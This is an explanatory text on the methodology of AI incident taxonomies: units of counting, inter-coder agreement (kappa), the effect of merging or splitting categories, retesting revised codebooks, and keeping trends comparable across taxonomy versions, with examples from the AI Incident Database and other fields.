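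The choice of unit also affects any trend. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 1 September 2018, and the scandal came to public attention that year. But one news story in the record dates the false accusations from 2013, and another describes a mother who received a demand for repayment in 2012. Coding by family would spread the case over several years. It would also add 26,000 family records to about 1,600 others, so this one case would make up 94% of the database.

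There is also a problem with the reports, because two of the six concern a different system, a welfare algorithm used by the city of Rotterdam. A coder who read only those two could name the wrong developer and the wrong benefit. Moving them to another record would fix this without changing the taxonomy.

The right unit to count depends on the question. Counting faulty government systems requires one record for the scandal, while estimating how many people AI has harmed requires a count of the families. A database can support both uses by keeping one record that lists each kind of harm event and the number of people it affected.

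### Choosing a remedy

Adding a decision rule is usually the easiest fix, since it leaves the categories and most old labels intact. The best rules refer to something coders can check. On CSET's form for the AI Incident Database, annotators record whether an incident occurred in a domain with physical objects, whether the system was already on sale or in use, and whether developers were testing it under controlled conditions. These facts bear on whether harm was likely.

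*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that the questions reduced variation between CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate it. The paper concludes that definitions, examples and procedures in general also reduce variation without eliminating it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. It gives no agreement figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. According to the paper, it is also inherently difficult to know whether an intangible harm definitely occurred. If coders still have the same disputes after several rounds of revision, it may be better to publish both coders' labels than to keep rewriting the definition.

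Splitting a category makes sense when its cases need different responses. Broken equipment and misused equipment call for different safety measures, so a single "Equipment" category does little to help prevent accidents. But novice coders in the outdoor study had trouble telling the two apart. A split is worthwhile only if coders can usually find the fact that separates the new categories.

A list should be split into facets when two labels both fit the same case because they answer different questions. For example, "helmet not worn" involves an object (the helmet) and an action (not wearing it). With a facet for each, the coder wouldn't have to choose between an equipment code and a behaviour code.

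Coders also need a way to answer "cannot tell". Under an earlier version of CSET's taxonomy, shown on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, coders marked 41 of 100 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as "near miss" and 44 as "unclear/unknown". Without the last option, they would have had to guess in nearly half the cases. The rule for deaths was weaker, because coders had to enter "false" if there was no evidence that anyone had died. They entered "false" for 92 incidents and "true" for 8, and the 92 may include some where the reports didn't cover the outcome.

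Mandatory reporting wouldn't remove the need for a "cannot tell" option. The database's editors point out that companies may not log enough about what a system did, and that someone may destroy the logs. "Cannot tell" should also be separate from "does not apply". For example, GMF's technical failure causes don't apply to a deepfake made with software that worked as intended.

### What merging costs

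Merging two confused categories nearly always looks like a success, because the disputes between them disappear. Suppose two coders sort 100 invented incidents into fraud (A), impersonation (B) and dangerous advice (C):

| | Coder 2: A | Coder 2: B | Coder 2: C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: A | 25 | 8 | 1 | 34 |
| Coder 1: B | 8 | 25 | 1 | 34 |
| Coder 1: C | 1 | 1 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 34 | 34 | 32 | 100 |

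They agree on 80 incidents. Chance would produce 33.4% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.334) ÷ (1 − 0.334) = 0.70. If the tester merges categories A and B, the 16 disputes between A and B count as agreements. Observed agreement rises to 96%, chance agreement to 56.5%, and kappa to 0.91.

The labels now carry less information, with their entropy falling from 1.58 bits to 0.90. An investigator who sees the label "A or B" doesn't know whether to look for missing money or a cloned voice.

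Some of the lost information was noise. Knowing one coder's label removed 0.80 bits of uncertainty about the other's before the merger and removes 0.67 bits after it, so the information the coders shared fell by much less than the entropy did. The merger still removed a distinction that the coders often agreed on. Of the 66 incidents that both coders put in A or B, they chose the same category for 50 (76%).

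A decision rule might improve agreement nearly as much as merging A and B, while losing less information. If a new rule settled 12 of the 16 disputes, half as A and half as B, kappa would be 0.88 and the labels would keep all 1.58 bits. If most of the disputes concern scams with cloned voices, separate facets for method and aim would be better still, because impersonation is the method and fraud is the aim. If the tester only wants a more reliable total, coders can keep recording A and B separately and the published table can add them together, because incidents recorded only as "A or B" can't be separated later.

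A higher kappa is weak evidence for a merger anyway. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that almost any table with three or more categories has one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. The proof uses an earlier result, which says that merging a pair raises kappa if:

disputes between the pair ÷ disputes expected between the pair by chance > all disputes ÷ all disputes expected by chance

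In the example, A and B have 16 disputes where chance would produce 23.1, a ratio of 0.69. This is higher than the ratio for the whole table, 20 ÷ 66.6 = 0.30, so merging A with B would raise kappa. The ratio for A and C is only 2 ÷ 21.8 = 0.09, so merging them would lower kappa to 0.60.

A tester can merge categories more than once. In data on the occupations of 3,500 British fathers and sons, Warrens raised kappa from 0.18 to 0.41 by merging five categories into two, one step at a time. Warrens warns that a scale improved by statistics alone may become more reliable but stop making sense. The ratio is more useful for finding pairs of categories that coders confuse, so that the tester can read the disputed cases.

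### Two revisions in other fields

In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) studied software inspectors at a German company who sorted defects into 11 types. One pair of inspectors had a kappa of 0.66 on 99 defects, and another pair had 0.82 on 41. The first pair often disagreed about "Data" and "Assignment". Merging those two types raised the first pair's kappa to 0.73 and left the second pair's at 0.82.

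Some merger would almost certainly have raised kappa, so the increase doesn't show much. Better evidence that the categories were at fault is that developers had separately said they sometimes found the two types hard to distinguish, and that the scheme's descriptions of both mention declarations, the lines of code that introduce a variable. With only 41 defects, about two thirds of them of one type, the second pair had few chances to confuse the two, so its unchanged score is weak evidence that the first pair was the problem. El Emam and Wieczorek suggest either clarifying "Data" or merging it with "Assignment". They recalculated kappa on the same defects, so they tested neither change on new ones.

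In *Which code is it?*, Taylor, Goode and colleagues (2015) retested the outdoor-accident taxonomy after revising it. Thirteen human factors experts used it to code three incident reports, and their agreement was much better than with the original. However, the experts still had trouble distinguishing certain codes, put some of the people involved in the wrong categories and went beyond what the reports said.

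The revision probably helped, but the test had also changed. The first test used risk managers and ten reports, and experts might have agreed more even with the old codes. Goode and colleagues later found that practitioners agreed poorly on the specific codes, so the expert test was an unreliable guide to how well the scheme would work for its users.

### Retesting on new incidents

A revised definition needs to be tested on new incidents, for the same reason the MIT pilot's revised prompts needed a new test. Coders may also remember how the team settled the old incidents.

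Testing a revised definition on new incidents can still show a false improvement. Suppose coders' true agreement rate is 85% for each of ten categories, and the tester measures it on 100 incidents per category. The worst category will typically score about 80% by chance. If the tester rewrites that category's definition without improving it, agreement in the next sample will probably return to about 85%, and the rewrite will seem to have worked.

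The tester can avoid this by comparing the old and new codebooks on the same fresh incidents. The tester randomly assigns each codebook to coders who haven't seen either version, so that luck in the first test, easier incidents or better coders can't easily explain a difference. This design would also have shown how much of the improvement in the outdoor study came from the revision. It needs a reasonable number of incidents. With 100 per codebook, an increase in kappa from 0.70 to 0.88 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.14, so a much smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

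The tester should also check the neighbouring categories. A rule that moves doubtful cases out of "fraud" may settle the boundary with "impersonation" but create new disagreement about the boundary with "misinformation".

### Keeping trends comparable

Every revision makes old and new counts harder to compare. Sidhu and colleagues ask how a taxonomy can stay meaningful as technology changes without being revised so often that counts can't be compared over time. Maintainers can at least collect proposed changes, make them together at set intervals, and number each version.

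Every label should include the taxonomy's version number. The AI Incident Database asks designers for unique category identifiers, but an identifier such as "2.1" isn't enough if the category's definition later changes. For the automatic labels on Incident 101, the database records the prompt version, how many times the classifier has labelled the incident and whether a person has corrected the result. It also keeps labels from the two versions of CSET's taxonomy separate. A researcher can then tell whether a label changed because of new information or a new codebook.

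A mapping shows what happened to each category between versions of a taxonomy. The earlier version of CSET's taxonomy rated a system's autonomy as high, medium or low, and the second edition uses levels 1, 2 and 3. The definitions match closely, but level 1 is the most autonomous, so anyone who assumed that higher numbers meant more autonomy would reverse the results.

Maintainers can generally convert old labels automatically when a category is renamed or merged, but they must recode old incidents when a category is split. For example, the severity label "moderate" in the AI Incident Database's earlier CSET labels covers both people who were injured and people who were nearly injured. The second edition distinguishes harm events from near misses, so someone has to reread the incidents labeled "moderate" to recode them.

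When there are too many incidents to recode them all, a random sample can show how much of a trend comes from the new definition. Suppose a database classifies 6% of one year's 1,000 incidents as privacy incidents, then widens "privacy" to include covert filming and classifies 9% of the next year's 1,000 that way. Coders apply both definitions to a random sample of 200 incidents from the first year. They find 12 privacy incidents (6%) with the old definition and 17 (8.5%) with the new one, including all 12 found with the old.

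The new definition therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points, which would explain most of the 3-point rise. But this estimate is based on five incidents, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 6 points, so the change in definition could account for anywhere from about a third of the rise to all of it. The maintainers would need to recode a larger sample, or all 1,000 incidents, before reporting a trend in privacy harms.
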